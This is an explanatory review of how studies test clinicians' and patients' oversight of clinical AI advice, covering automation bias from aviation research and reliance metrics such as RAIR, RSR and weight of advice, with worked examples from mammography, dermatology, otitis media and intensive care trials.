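# Clinicians, Patients and AI Advice: How Studies of Human Oversight and Shared Decision-Making in Clinical AI Are Designed

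## What is a clinician who oversees AI expected to do?

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that draws conclusions about a patient from scans, test results, medical notes or the patient's own words. Most of it produces AI advice, meaning a diagnosis, risk estimate, ranking or recommendation shown to a person who then decides. That person is usually a clinician, such as a doctor or nurse, but sometimes the patient. Hospitals and regulators rely on that person to notice when the advice is wrong. Studies testing whether people do notice began in aircraft cockpits, long before today's AI reached hospitals.

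### Four kinds of advice

The strongest evidence for AI support is in image reading. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews trials of AI-supported reading, including the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard screening, in which two readers examine each set of breast X-rays. Readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in standard screening, and did 44% less reading. Cancers that were diagnosed between screening rounds were no more common in the AI group.

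Risk scores run in the background and raise an alert when they get high enough. The Epic Sepsis Model warns hospital staff that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before anyone independent had evaluated it. Wong and colleagues evaluated it in 2021 across 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false.

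Chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from text and answer questions in ordinary language. In a 2024 trial that Sánchez also reviews, Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases and let half of them use GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, alongside their usual references. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

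AI can draft visit notes, discharge summaries and replies to patients' messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. Evaluators often rated the drafts as good as or better than clinicians' own answers. But in live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts, had to edit nearly all of them before sending, and did not consistently save time.

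Each of these cases requires a different kind of checking. A radiologist needs only seconds to look again at the spot the software marked. To check a chatbot's diagnosis, a physician may have to do most of the reasoning the chatbot was supposed to save. Sánchez suggests that this is one reason AI has helped more with images than with open-ended diagnosis, though nobody has tested the idea directly. Errors in drafted text can be easy to miss, because a summary can read well and still leave out something important. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, a study of AI-written discharge documents, points to such omissions, and to inaccuracies, in otherwise coherent text.

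### Why put a human in the loop?

A human in the loop is a person who reviews AI output and can change or reject it before it affects care. *Clinical AI in Radiology* describes how the radiologist edits the system's output before it enters the patient's record and remains responsible for the final reading. The World Health Organization also says that humans should stay in control of medical decisions.

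The safety argument is that people and software make different mistakes, so each can catch some of the other's. Software doesn't get tired as clinicians do, but it can fail when patients differ from those in its training data. Clinicians also know things about the patient that were never entered into the computer. Suppose a tool misses 10 cancers in 100 and a radiologist working alone misses 20. If their misses are unrelated, the two together miss only 2 in 100.

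That figure of 2 is correct only if the radiologist can tell right advice from wrong, has the time and information to check it, is free to disagree with it, and looks as carefully with the tool on as with it off.

Sometimes nobody at the bedside could recognize the fault. Staff saw the sepsis alerts one patient at a time, and Sánchez points out that a clinician in that position cannot judge how a score performs across a whole hospital. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a broad review, calls a human in the loop insufficient where clinicians cannot reliably detect errors, lack time to question outputs or face too many of them. *Evaluating Fiscal Credibility Through the Lens of Durability*, an analysis of AI-written clinical notes, proposes that clinicians have a finite "verification budget", a useful phrase, though the paper does not quantify it. Information matters just as much as time.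 A doctor who signs a discharge summary for a patient somebody else treated may have no way to see what is missing from it.

A clinician's freedom to disagree with an AI system depends partly on authority and technical means. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for hospitals, advises that the people who oversee a system need both, so that they can adapt it or switch it off. European law makes some of these conditions mandatory for high-risk systems. But Sánchez observes that a clinician can satisfy a human-in-the-loop requirement by countersigning a recommendation without examining it.

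### Automation bias in the cockpit

By the 1990s, computers in airliners were planning routes and diagnosing faults as well as holding the plane level. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied how this affected professional pilots. They used the term for errors that arise when people rely on automated cues instead of looking and thinking for themselves. The term now refers more broadly to the tendency to give automated advice more weight than the other evidence warrants.

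It produces two types of error. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong advice, either without checking it or despite evidence against it. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that separates the two. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which they tracked a target with a joystick, reported their position as they passed points on a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map never were. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that needed a response and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

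Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Those with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (about 65%), although they could have caught every one by checking the gauges or the map. They did not seem to trust the aid blindly, since on average they guessed that it was about 81% reliable when it was 94% reliable. Overall, students with the aid still handled more of the 100 events correctly, about 89 against 84, so anyone who looked only at the total would have recommended the aid without seeing the new errors.

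In a follow-up with 144 students, two-person crews made as many omission and commission errors as students working alone. Teaching students about the two types of error beforehand reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not change omission errors.

Students in a laboratory have little at stake, so results from trained pilots matter. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the warning display falsely indicated an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. The experimenters had reminded them of five other signs of fire they could check, and the pilots later wrote that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

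*Black Box Warning*, a paper on LLMs in infectious disease, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. Some patients then received heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners they did not need.

### Relying too much and too little

Clinicians can also rely on AI too little. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation, which is relying on it too much, from disuse, which is neglecting it. They traced disuse largely to false alarms. When a condition is rare, even a fairly good detector will produce mostly false alarms, and designers often forget this when they decide how sensitive to make an alarm. If a sepsis alert is false seven times in eight, a nurse who learns to ignore it will usually be right, but will also ignore the one alert in eight that is real.

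Current research on clinical AI defines over-reliance as following AI advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance as rejecting it when it is right. Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, define appropriate reliance as the ability to accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice, which researchers can score case by case. If a study counts only over-reliance, a clinician who rejects all advice will get a perfect score, as will one who accepts all advice if it counts only under-reliance.

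Over-reliance and automation bias overlap, but over-reliance is an outcome, while automation bias is a way of weighing evidence. If a tool is right 94 times in 100 and a busy clinician cannot check it, following the tool is reasonable, even though it will sometimes result in over-reliance. Skitka's students could not justify following wrong advice in this way, because they had infallible gauges in front of them. Few clinicians ever have an infallible gauge, so it is harder in medicine to say which wrong decisions were unreasonable.

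### Why an accurate tool does not guarantee accurate readers

Researchers first applied the cockpit findings to medicine in breast screening. Computer-aided detection (CAD), a forerunner of today's image-reading AI, marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for a human reader to assess. US regulators approved it in 1998, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of screening mammograms for patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people.

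Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, studied what readers do when such a tool fails. They assembled 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer, and deliberately included 20 cancers on which the tool had failed, marking the wrong place on 11 and nothing on 9. Twenty British readers saw the cases with the tool's marks and called back only 21% of the unmarked cancers for further tests. Because this was so low, the team showed the same films to 19 other readers without the tool, and they called back 46% of those cancers.

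The comparison has weak points. The team could not assign readers to the two groups at random, and no real clinic would see so many failures in one sitting. Some of the cancers were probably invisible on film. Excluding the six most doubtful cancers raised both figures, to 33% and 54%, but a gap remained.

Alberdi and colleagues thought some readers had stopped searching too early when they saw no marks. Others may have noticed something odd but been reassured by the absence of marks. That reassurance was somewhat reasonable, because the tool put about two marks on the average case, most of them false, so a film with no marks was informative. The same pattern has appeared with newer software. In a 2026 eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British screening readers had a median sensitivity (the share of cancers a reader catches) of 71% unaided and 39% with the AI on cancers that the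 AI missed. That study was also small and included many cases that the AI got wrong.

A little algebra shows what an accuracy figure for the tool leaves out. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the AI is right, *a* the share of those in which the person ends up right, and *b* the share in which the person ends up right although the AI is wrong. Then

accuracy of the person with AI = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

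Testing the software by itself measures *p* but not *a* or *b*. In the mammography experiment, the tool marked 10 of the 30 cancers correctly, so *p* was one third. Readers with the tool caught 81% of those cancers (*a*) and about 39% of the rest (*b*), or roughly 53% of all the cancers. Readers without it caught 90% and 57% of the same two groups, or 68% overall. Most of the loss came from the lower *b*. In the GPT-4 trial, the problem was probably more with *a*, since the model could produce good answers but physicians who had it scored little better than those who did not. Goh and colleagues suggested that physicians may have written poor prompts, held on to a first impression or dismissed correct suggestions, but did not test any of these explanations.

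CAD did not appear to help in everyday practice either. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, compared 625,625 mammograms from US clinics. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Early laboratory studies had reported high sensitivity for the software, but in the clinic a radiologist had to dismiss thousands of false marks for every extra cancer that CAD might reveal. Because the clinics had not adopted CAD at random, the comparison cannot establish what effect CAD had, but it makes a large benefit unlikely.

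*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) brought together the aviation and medical research, screening 13,821 papers and keeping 74. Most of the research showed that decision support improved performance overall, often with too little attention to the errors it introduced. Workload, time pressure, task complexity, trust and experience all affected how much people over-relied on decision support. Because these factors lie outside the algorithm, two hospitals that buy the same software can get different results.

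### The patient

In shared decision-making (SDM), the clinician and patient compare the reasonable options and choose based on the patient's informed preferences. The clinician brings knowledge of the options and their likely outcomes, and the patient brings a view of which outcomes matter most.

AI advice can enter the conversation between clinician and patient without anyone mentioning it. If the clinician accepts a risk estimate that is double the true risk, the patient weighs surgery against waiting using the wrong number, and then lives with the result. Patients seem to want someone to check the AI's output. Bjelogrlic and colleagues ran workshops at Geneva University Hospitals with a self-selected panel of staff, students, patients and caregivers. Human review of automated decisions was the requirement with the most support, backed by 84% of participants.

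Patients also use these systems directly. Bjelogrlic and colleagues divide the uses of clinical AI into five groups by what the system influences: what the patient knows, what the clinician knows, which patients are seen first, the diagnosis, and the treatment. Their example of the first is a public symptom chatbot. When a patient consults one at home, no clinician checks its advice, so the patient has to check it with less medical knowledge than a clinician has.

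## How do researchers measure whether reliance on AI is appropriate?

A clinician whose final answer matches correct AI advice may have followed the advice or may have already known the answer. To distinguish these cases, most researchers who study reliance collect two answers to each case, one before the advice appears and one after. Raees and Papangelis (2026) found this kind of design in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*.

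When researchers record a person's answer before showing the AI's advice, they can sort every case into four groups by whether the person and the AI were each right. If both were right, the advice can only confirm the person's answer. If both were wrong, following the advice either changes nothing or replaces one wrong answer with another. The choice to follow the advice matters in the other two groups, where following it corrects an error if only the AI was right and creates one if only the person was right.

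### RAIR and RSR

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, turned these two kinds of disagreement into two rates. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right, and relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the reverse:

RAIR = cases in which the person switched to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI right

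RSR = cases in which the person kept the right answer ÷ all cases in which the person was first right and the AI wrong

RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. A person who accepts all advice scores 1 on RAIR and 0 on RSR, and a person who ignores all advice scores the reverse. Someone who tosses a coin at every disagreement scores about 0.5 on both, which can look like moderate skill. To check for this, researchers can compare RAIR, which is how often people switch when the advice is right, with 1 − RSR, which is how often they switch when it is wrong. Unless RAIR is larger, people are not telling good advice from bad.

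Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases where the person's initial answer matched the AI's, because an observer can't tell whether someone who then keeps that answer is relying on the AI or on themselves.

### A worked example from dermatology

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used both rates to study CORA, an LLM-based assistant that searches medical texts before answering and cites the passages it used. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and citations, rated whether each cited passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own. They never learned whether CORA's answers were correct.

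Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. The published totals are enough to work out what happened in all four groups:

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Ended right | Ended wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 | 61 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 | 17 |
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 | 44 |

RAIR was 110/171, or 64.3%, and RSR was 31/48, or 64.6%. The physicians switched 64% of the time when CORA was right and 35% of the time when it was wrong, so they could to some extent distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice. The RSR estimate is less precise because it is based on only 48 decisions, and its 95% confidence interval is 51% to 78%.

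The change in accuracy is simply gains minus losses, divided by all decisions:

(110 − 23) ÷ 736 = 87 ÷ 736 = 11.8 percentage points

Only 17 of those 23 losses count against RSR. In the other six, the physician was right and CORA agreed, but the physician still switched to a wrong answer. Neither rate includes these six cases, which are few but make up about a quarter of the losses.

RAIR and RSR measure how people respond when they disagree with the AI. The net effect on accuracy also depends on how often each kind of disagreement occurs. In this study, CORA could correct 171 of the physicians' errors and spoil 48 of their right answers. If those numbers were reversed and the physicians behaved the same way, they would correct about 31 errors and lose about 61 right answers, so their accuracy would fall. Planting many errors in the advice creates more cases where the AI could spoil a right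 answer, so the change in accuracy in such an experiment poorly predicts the change in a clinic. A better AI has the opposite effect. Chanda and colleagues chose Llama-4 Scout, an open model, to generate CORA's answers because a clinic could run it on its own computers, although it was weaker than the best model they tested.

No group of physicians reconsidered their answers without CORA, so a second look alone may explain part of the gain. The last row of the table shows that physicians corrected none of the 44 wrong answers on which CORA was also wrong. This is some evidence against that explanation, though those may have been the hardest questions.

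Chanda and colleagues place these physicians' reliance on CORA in the best quadrant of a chart of RAIR against RSR. Schemmer and colleagues set a stricter test, under which reliance is appropriate only if the person with AI outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. The physicians did not meet this test, because they reached 82.6% accuracy with CORA, while CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%).

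### When a citation seems to support the answer

Both rates varied with how the physicians rated the citations. They took right advice more often when they thought at least one cited passage supported CORA's answer (93 of 121 cases, 76.9%) than when they thought none did (17 of 50, 34.0%). But when the advice was wrong, they kept their own right answer less often if they saw support (8 of 23 cases, 34.8%) than if they saw none (23 of 25, 92.0%).

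The second contrast is based on 48 decisions, and the confidence interval around 34.8% is 17% to 53%. A more basic problem is that the researchers did not assign citation support at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who were already half persuaded may have rated the passages generously, in which case the rating would reflect persuasion rather than cause it. The study also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would settle this by pairing right and wrong answers with passages that support them, passages that merely share their topic, passages that contradict them, or no passages.

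Going by the citations was reasonable. Among the disagreements where the physician saw support in the citations and one side was right, CORA was right in 121 of 144. Switching to CORA's answer in those cases corrected 93 answers and made 15 wrong. But if the pattern is real, physicians who check the sources are least likely to catch a wrong answer when it comes with a plausible source. Other displays meant to help people judge advice, such as confidence scores, may have the same weakness.

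### One name, three rates

Studies that report "over-reliance" may define it differently, and the same physicians' answers can produce very different rates depending on the definition. Raees and Papangelis describe an older method that ignores the first answer and counts every wrong final answer given after wrong advice. By that method, over-reliance on CORA was 61 of 92, or 66%. If only physicians whose first answer was right are counted, it was 17 of 48, or 35%. A third formula in the same review divides those 17 cases by all cases of initial disagreement, which gives at most 8%.

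The older approach has a use, since a wrong diagnosis can harm a patient whether or not the doctor would have reached it alone. But it is a poor measure of how the AI affected the doctor, because it counts errors the doctor had already made as errors caused by the AI.

### Agreement and switching

The simplest measure is the share of final answers that match the AI's, but doctors with the same share can differ in accuracy. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and two doctors each accept 80 of its answers. One accepts the 80 right answers, rejects the 20 wrong ones, and gets all 100 right. The other chooses which 80 to accept at random and gets about 68 right.

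In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) found that agreement with the AI reached 81% in four medical studies with 330 clinicians, but how much the AI improved decisions varied widely. Clinicians reading MRI scans held on to their first answers so firmly that they lost much of the possible benefit.

The switching rate is a little more informative. It is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. But it still counts good and bad switches together, as a study of ear infections illustrates.

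In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) asked 259 Swedish primary care physicians and medical students to diagnose 21 photographs of eardrums as normal, acute infection, or fluid behind the eardrum without acute infection. Participants then saw the same photographs in a new order, this time with a probability for each diagnosis that was presented as an AI's. The researchers had made up the probabilities so that they pointed to the right diagnosis on 18 photographs and the wrong one on 3.

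In the ear study, when either the participant or the supposed AI was right but not both, participants switched to the AI's verdict in 52% of cases, which seems close to the 58% for CORA. Separating the ear study's cases by who was right gives a RAIR of 784/1,530, or 51%, and an RSR of 148/322, or 46%. Participants gave up a right answer after wrong advice (54%) about as readily as they gave up a wrong answer after right advice (51%). Their accuracy still rose, because the advice was right on six photographs in seven.

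Two things weaken that conclusion. The three photographs with wrong advice were harder (participants' accuracy before any advice was 41%, compared with 67% for the rest), so participants had less reason to keep their first answers. The published counts also imply a final accuracy of 70%, but Hedman and colleagues report 75%. The discrepancy affects only photographs with correct advice, so the RSR is unaffected, but the true RAIR could be as high as about two thirds.

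Some of the switching was probably not reliance on the advice. In 44 of the 455 cases where the participant and the advice were both wrong, the participant found the right answer on the second viewing, which nobody in the CORA study did. People who diagnose the whole set again have more opportunity to change their minds for reasons other than the advice than people who decide immediately whether to keep an answer.

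### Technology-dominance ratios

Hedman and colleagues used ratios from *AI Shall Have No Dominion* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) and did not report RAIR or RSR. That paper uses "technological dominance" to mean the influence an AI system has on human judgement. It sorts decisions into eight patterns by whether the first answer, the AI's advice and the final answer were right. Its labels can confuse newcomers, because a person who drops a wrong answer for the AI's right one shows "beneficial over-reliance", while elsewhere over-reliance means following wrong advice.

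The ear study reports three ratios:

- *Technological impact* is the odds of a right answer with AI divided by the odds without it. It was 1.4, and anything above 1 is an overall improvement.
- *Automation bias*, in a narrower sense than usual, compares right answers lost after wrong advice with right answers kept. It was 1.2, close to 174 ÷ 148.
- *Detrimental algorithmic aversion* compares wrong answers kept despite right advice with wrong answers corrected. It was 0.94, close to 746 ÷ 784.

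Campagner and colleagues give the exact formulas, which compare odds instead of raw counts, but the results here are nearly the same. The second and third ratios therefore contain much the same information as RSR and RAIR but are harder to read. An automation bias of 1 means that people lost about half of the right answers they could have lost.

A cutoff of 1 between good and bad reliance is therefore lenient. Physicians with at least 11 years of experience scored 0.9, which means that they gave up nearly half of their right answers when the advice was wrong. Their accuracy on those three photographs fell from 56% to 36%. Hedman and colleagues nevertheless conclude that wrong suggestions did not mislead these physicians.

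### Weight of advice

A diagnosis is usually either accepted or rejected, but a doctor can move a dose part of the way towards the AI's suggestion. Weight of advice measures how far:

weight of advice = |final dose − first dose| ÷ |advised dose − first dose|

Suppose a doctor plans to give 100 ml of fluid an hour, the AI recommends 200, and the doctor orders 150. The weight of advice is the doctor's change (50) divided by the difference between the AI's recommendation and the original plan (100), which is 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it fully gives 1. Raees and Papangelis swap the numerator and denominator in their printed formula. If the AI recommends the rate the doctor had already planned, the denominator is zero and the measure is undefined.

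Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, measured weight of advice in a simulated intensive care ward. Thirty-eight physicians prescribed fluids and a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis, before and after seeing doses from a fictitious AI. Of 228 recommendations, 152 were safe and 76 were dangerously high or low. Weight of advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. Yet when asked whether they would stop the AI if it were about to give the dose automatically, the physicians said yes for 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones, which shows that they noticed a difference.

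Weight of advice can miss danger partly because it is a proportion. A doctor who starts at 100 ml an hour and moves a tenth of the way towards an extreme recommendation of 1,100 adds 100 ml an hour. A doctor who starts at the same rate and moves halfway towards a recommendation of 200 adds only 50. The first doctor's weight of advice is lower, at 0.1 compared with 0.5, even though the treatment changes more.

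Some researchers report how much AI advice changes a decision. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, found that AI advice shifted the fluid doses that 86 intensive care doctors prescribed by an average of 90 ml an hour. Clinicians can picture this change more easily than a ratio, but neither number shows whether the new dose was better. Nobody knows the best dose for a given sepsis patient, so researchers cannot calculate RAIR or RSR and can only check whether doctors avoid extreme doses.

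### Confidence

People use advice more safely if they can tell when they might be wrong. Researchers test this by asking participants how confident they are in their answers and comparing those ratings with their accuracy. Ideally, the answers people give with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Many studies use a rating scale instead of percentages, so they can only check whether confidence and accuracy rise and fall together.

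In the ear study, confidence and accuracy rose together overall, with average confidence increasing from 3.9 to 4.2 on a six-point scale when participants used AI. On the three photographs with wrong advice, however, accuracy dropped from 41% to 25% while confidence stayed at 3.2. Participants were less confident about these photographs than about the others, so their confidence gave some indication of their accuracy. But it did not fall when the wrong advice lowered their accuracy, so a supervisor watching for a loss of confidence would have had no warning.

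### Trust ratings compared with behaviour

Trust questionnaires are inexpensive and common, but they don't measure reliance directly. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behavior. In their experiment, 199 online participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Those who saw only the AI's verdict and those who also saw an explanation reported almost equal trust, at 4.45 and 4.40 out of 7. When participants were initially wrong and the AI was right, the first group switched to the AI's answer 30% of the time and the second group 39% of the time, a measure called RAIR.

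*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) describes a pilot study in which 59 nurses and 9 physicians each read 21 short fictional cases with an AI recommendation. The recommendation was right in 10 cases and deliberately wrong in 11. For each case, participants accepted or rejected the recommendation and rated their trust in it, its transparency and how likely they were to act on it. They learned whether it was right only after responding.

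Participants trusted wrong recommendations 0.77 points less than right ones on a seven-point scale, after adjustment for other factors. They still accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 right ones (16%). Average trust dropped to about 3.5 on the first wrong recommendation, but 28 of the 68 participants accepted it.

The two results are compatible because accepting is a yes-or-no choice, and a person can trust a recommendation somewhat less than usual and still trust it enough to accept it. Choudhury and colleagues also caution that averages cannot show whether anyone recognized an error and accepted the recommendation anyway. But the pilot does rule out using a drop in average trust as evidence that people will reject bad advice.

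The figure of one half needs care for other reasons. One of the two sets of cases had a 45-second limit, and the researchers counted 50 missing decisions as rejections. Excluding these changes little, with 52% of wrong advice accepted and 13% of right advice rejected. More importantly, the AI was wrong more often than right, unlike any a clinic would buy, and participants earned points for spotting its errors, which should have made them more suspicious than usual. Participants also never gave their own answer before seeing the advice, so it is impossible to tell whether a nurse who accepted a wrong diagnosis was swayed by it or would have made the same mistake anyway. Neither RAIR nor RSR can therefore be calculated.

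## How are experiments with recorded or written cases built?

Most evidence on how clinicians use AI advice comes from studies in which no patient's care depended on the decision. In a reader study, clinicians interpret a set of medical images or recordings with and without AI. In a vignette study, participants make decisions about written or recorded cases. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies in which at least 30 health professionals worked with AI advice. Of these, 26 were surveys, 17 were laboratory simulations and only 2 took place in real care. Twelve used simulated AI, so the researchers controlled the advice. Only five measured all three of clinicians' attitudes, actions and performance. Without all three, a poor result is hard to explain, because clinicians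 may have distrusted the AI, ignored it or followed incorrect advice.

Researchers often use recorded cases because they already know the diagnosis and can give wrong advice without hurting anyone. Several design choices determine what they can learn, and the first is what to compare the AI advice with.

### Choosing the comparison

Comparing clinicians with and without AI shows whether a tool helps overall. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews such software before it goes on sale. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the FDA's guidance for makers of image-reading tools, describes clinicians reading without the software as the usual comparison. For a tool that acts as a second reader, a company can instead compare a clinician using the tool with two clinicians reading each case. This test is tougher because a second clinician would also catch some of the first one's errors.

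Some researchers show participants only correct AI advice. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, showed 231 emergency physicians in Türkiye 20 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with a pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung). They used real software but included only X-rays that it had read correctly. Physicians initially dismissed a subtle pneumothorax 339 times, and in 211 of those cases (62%) they ordered a CT scan after seeing the AI's mark. This is useful evidence that an alert can help physicians catch a diagnosis they first missed. The study could not measure over-reliance, however, because a physician who believed every mark would always have been right.

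To study over-reliance, researchers need wrong advice as well. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared 27 radiologists' accuracy when a supposed AI was right and when it was wrong. Among the least experienced readers, the gap was 60 percentage points. But every reading came with a suggestion, so the gap combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice, and only a group without AI could separate them. If those readers would have scored 60% alone, for example, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 40 points and right advice raised it by about 20.

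To show whether participants defer to wrong advice because it comes from a computer, an experiment must also present the same advice as coming from a human. Sánchez describes such an experiment, in which physicians' accuracy fell about equally whether they thought the advice came from an AI or a human expert.

### Parallel groups and crossover

In a parallel-group experiment, researchers randomly assign each participant to one condition, as in the GPT-4 trial with 50 physicians. Nobody sees a case twice, so memory cannot distort the result. However, physicians vary widely in skill, and a small trial has too few physicians for these differences to average out. The trial's 95% confidence interval for the effect of GPT-4 ran from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8, which is consistent with a modest benefit.

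A crossover experiment puts each person through both conditions, which removes most of the variation in skill from the comparison. In one study from Jackson and colleagues' review, published in 2023, researchers at a Beijing hospital asked 40 clinicians to check 200 knee MRI scans for a torn anterior cruciate ligament. They randomly chose who would start with AI and who without it. After a 14-day washout period, intended to let memories fade, everyone read the same scans under the other condition. Average accuracy was 87.2% without AI and 96.4% with it.

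Pairing each clinician's two readings of each scan gave 8,000 pairs. In 833 of them, the AI was right and the clinician was right only with it. In 132, the AI was wrong and the clinician was right only without it. The published percentages imply a RAIR of about 97% and an RSR of about 76%. Yet all 20 clinicians the researchers interviewed denied that the AI had misled them.

As in the Swedish ear study, some changes between the two readings were probably unrelated to the advice. In about 0.8% of pairs, the clinician was wrong without AI and right with it, even though the AI was wrong. Some of the 132 apparent cases of automation bias may therefore be ordinary inconsistency. A third reading, again without AI, would have shown how many such cases to expect.

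Researchers disagree about how long the washout between readings should last. The FDA recommends at least four weeks. *Systematic review of the performance evaluation of clinicians* found 12 crossover studies, with washouts ranging from a few hours to two months. Clinicians can remember difficult cases for a long time, but over a long gap their diagnostic habits may change. The order of the readings also matters. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, three radiologists all read 180 chest X-rays with AI marks first and without them at least two weeks later, so any effect of practice would make the AI look worse. The FDA describes a crossover that avoids this by having readers use AI on half the cases in the first session and on the other half in the second.

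### Deciding before and after advice

Collecting both answers in one sitting, with the advice appearing after the first, is quicker and leaves little time for a participant's judgement to drift. The FDA warns that the second answer benefits from extra time as well as from AI, and that participants who know help is coming may commit less readily to their first answer. To reduce this reluctance, it suggests ending some randomly chosen cases after the first answer, without telling participants which ones until they have answered.

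People may also defend an answer they have already given. Barinov, Jairaj and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance Utilizing Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, had three radiologists judge 500 breast ultrasound cases alone and then again right after seeing an AI score. Four weeks later, they read 450 of the cases with the score visible from the start. The outcome was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen benign lump. The average AUC was 0.75 alone, 0.78 when the score came second and 0.82 when it was visible from the start. Each radiologist's AUC improved significantly only when the score was visible from the start.

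That small study came from the software's developer, and the best-performing arrangement always came last. But Jackson and colleagues also found a study in which clinicians performed better when they saw AI advice before making their own assessment. Before-and-after experiments may therefore underestimate how much AI advice, right or wrong, influences clinicians who see it immediately. The results of these experiments apply most directly to clinics that require clinicians to record an opinion before seeing the advice.

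### Testing two things at once

Factorial designs test combinations of two or more features. To find out whether explanations help, a researcher could present right and wrong advice, each with and without an explanation, giving four conditions. If explanations raise acceptance of right advice from 70% to 80% but also raise acceptance of wrong advice from 40% to 50%, they have only made the AI more persuasive. If acceptance of wrong advice falls to 30% instead, they have helped people tell right advice from wrong.

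This difference between two effects is called an interaction. With four equal groups, detecting an interaction takes about four times as many independent observations as detecting an overall effect of the same size. Many experiments are large enough to show that explanations change acceptance but too small to show whether they improve judgement.

### Sampling readers and cases

In a multi-reader multi-case study, several clinicians read many cases with and without AI. The analysis treats both readers and cases as samples because a hospital wants to know how its own radiologists will perform on its own patients, who were not in the study. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, a paper by FDA staff, explains that the results can extend to other clinicians and patients only if both samples are representative and the statistics allow for variation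 in both.

In a fully crossed study, every reader sees every case, which gives the most statistical power for a given number of cases. A split-plot study gives each group of readers its own batch of cases, so each person has less to read. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study in Singapore with 17 radiologists and 500 mammograms, cites advice to use at least four readers, and preferably more. Barinov and colleagues had three readers, so even with 500 cases they learned little about how radiologists in general would respond.

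### Real AI, simulated AI and seeded errors

When a study uses a real AI system, participants see the mistakes the system actually makes. The knee software was wrong on about 9% of the 200 scans, or roughly 18, so all 132 cases in which it seemed to mislead someone came from those scans. A more accurate tool would have been wrong on even fewer scans.

Researchers who simulate the AI can choose how often its advice is wrong and on which cases. In the chest X-ray study with eye tracking, the researchers drew the marks by hand and told the radiologists that an AI with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity had made them. Mistakes that researchers deliberately put in the advice are called seeded errors. If these errors are too obvious, the experiment will make oversight look easier than it is.

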